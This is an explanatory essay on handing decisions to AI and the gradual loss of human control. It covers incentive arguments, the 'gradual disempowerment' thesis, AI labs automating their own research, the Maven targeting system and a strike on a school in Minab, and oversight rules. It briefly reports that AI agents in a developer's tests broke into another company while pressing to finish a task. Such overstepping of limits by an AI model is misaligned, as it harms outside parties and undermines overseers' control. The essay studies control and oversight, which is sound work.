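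Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in the field. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. But it is usually easy to tell who is responsible for a car crash. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product and they think market forces arguably failed.

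Whether a company has humans review a model's decisions depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose a model errs once in every 1,000 decisions, each error costs $10 million, and a careful human review costs $500 per decision. Without review, the average loss is $10,000 per decision, so a company that bears the full loss will pay for a review that catches most errors. If the company bears only 2% of the loss, it expects to lose $200 per decision and saves money by skipping the review. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to correct this incentive, as it did for meatpacking and steamboats.

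Unreliability also becomes a weaker reason to keep people in charge as models improve. If the error rate in this example falls to one in 100,000, the average loss is $100, and even a company that pays for all the damage will drop the $500 review. Each such decision may be sensible, but together they leave people in charge only until the models become reliable.

### Losing control without a rebellion

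Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this process could end with people permanently losing control of their civilisation, even if no AI system ever rebels. They observe that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and their spending determines much of what companies produce.

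If AI does the work instead, this second reason disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that gain from AI would use their growing wealth to influence it too. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable while the economy increasingly serves purposes that aren't theirs. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of these resources.

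Handing decisions to models can lead to passive loss of control. Limits on individual models do little to prevent this, because it can happen even if every model does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping such a loss of control.

Their argument is mostly a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up so far, but the step from capable AI to powerless people is more doubtful. Retired people in many democracies have a great deal of political influence even though they don't work. But they live in countries where the officials, soldiers and taxpayers are still people, who can refuse orders or withhold their labour. Nobody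 has seen how well votes protect people when that is no longer true.

The two accounts disagree mainly about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that give up too much control to lose out to competitors, while Kulveit and colleagues expect this of companies that keep too much. Both can happen. A company is at a disadvantage if it delegates carelessly when failures are frequent, visible and easy to blame on somebody, or if it oversees models carefully when failures are rare or harm other people.

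In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which are systematic ways of reorganising relationships between people. On this view, a language model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text, although users feel they are dealing only with a machine.

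Farrell and Shalizi describe models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which understates the abilities of systems that now prove famous conjectures. Their comparison with bureaucracy is still useful, because a large bureaucracy can harm people without any official intending it, and can be very hard to correct even though people do all the work. Someone refused a loan, whether by a model or by an office, wants to know who made the decision, who can change it and how to reach them. Replacing the officials with a model makes these questions harder to answer if nobody at the bank can explain the refusal.

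### Handing AI research to AI

AI companies are testing both accounts on a large scale by automating their own development work. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), a September opinion article, says OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of the work of developing new models to AI. OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic wrote that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".

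Piper expects people's role to shrink to reading reports that AI systems write about their own experiments. Suppose 100,000 agents each write a one-page report every day. At two minutes a page, about 420 people working eight hours a day could read them all. A large company could afford that many readers. But they would learn only what the reports contained, and checking whether the experiments had been done properly would take far longer.

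Piper's title overstates the evidence. Neither company says it wants to lose control, both acknowledge the risks, and people still decide how much work to hand over. Piper is also arguing for regulation. But the quotations from the companies show clearly enough that they are moving toward less human control, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

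This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account fairly well. The companies are removing people from the work because AI does it faster, even though agents in OpenAI's own tests recently attacked another company. If unreliability strongly limited delegation, we should have seen that here. It might still limit delegation, since a bad model is expensive and a company that can't trust its research agents will get poor results from them. But this check works best on failures that lower a model's scores, which subliminal learning, where one model picks up another's traits from data that look harmless, needn't do.

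The case also exposes a weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has time to act in between. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a developer's testing programme. A model with an internet connection can do harm before anyone sells it, and regulators who watch only products won't anticipate that harm.

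### Maven and the school in Minab

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. Delegation to military AI has also had some of the gravest consequences. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

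Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. People could have had longer than that to decide on each target, because many worked in parallel and they may have prepared some targets long before. But that pace leaves much less time for second thoughts than a slower campaign would.

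One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

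We don't know whether AI caused this. Outdated information can mislead people who aren't using AI. The United States blamed old maps for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Palantir's statement could be true even if over-reliance on AI contributed, because software can work as designed while its users stop checking its inputs. An investigation would need to establish what Maven displayed, how old the underlying data were, who received the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on the decision.

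Even without those answers, the case shows that saying a person makes the final decision settles little. If the official accounts are right, a person approved this strike. The natural check on delegation is also weakest here, because the people harmed by a mistake are not the people who decide how much to delegate. And a military that fears a faster enemy has a reason to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed, the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. That pressure has left people with less time to make the decision, though it hasn't removed them from it.

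### Rules that keep authority with people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

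These requirements are sensible, but a person who can override a system must also notice when it is wrong. Participants in the aircraft experiments could reject any recommendation, and some still followed bad ones. The Act also doesn't cover systems built or used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a system like Maven. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training against automation bias, but it has no legal force.

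In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This addresses the behaviour behind that summer's break-ins, where agents kept going because they were trying to finish. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. A written rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, as the replays with Claude Mythos 5 showed.

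External limits on a model's authority don't depend on the model behaving well. A company could let an agent make payments of up to $100 on its own, cap the daily total so that the agent can't split a large payment into many small ones, and require a person's approval for anything bigger. That person should reach a decision before seeing the model's recommendation, since it is hard to judge independently after reading a confident answer. The company could also insert a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

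Reviewers also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for tasks that AI will soon take over, which would save money and speed up the handover. After a few years, a hospital or a bank might still have the legal right to overrule its models but have nobody left who could tell when to use it. Regulators could require organisations to make some important decisions without AI at regular intervals, so that enough people stay in practice to take back the decisions that AI normally makes.
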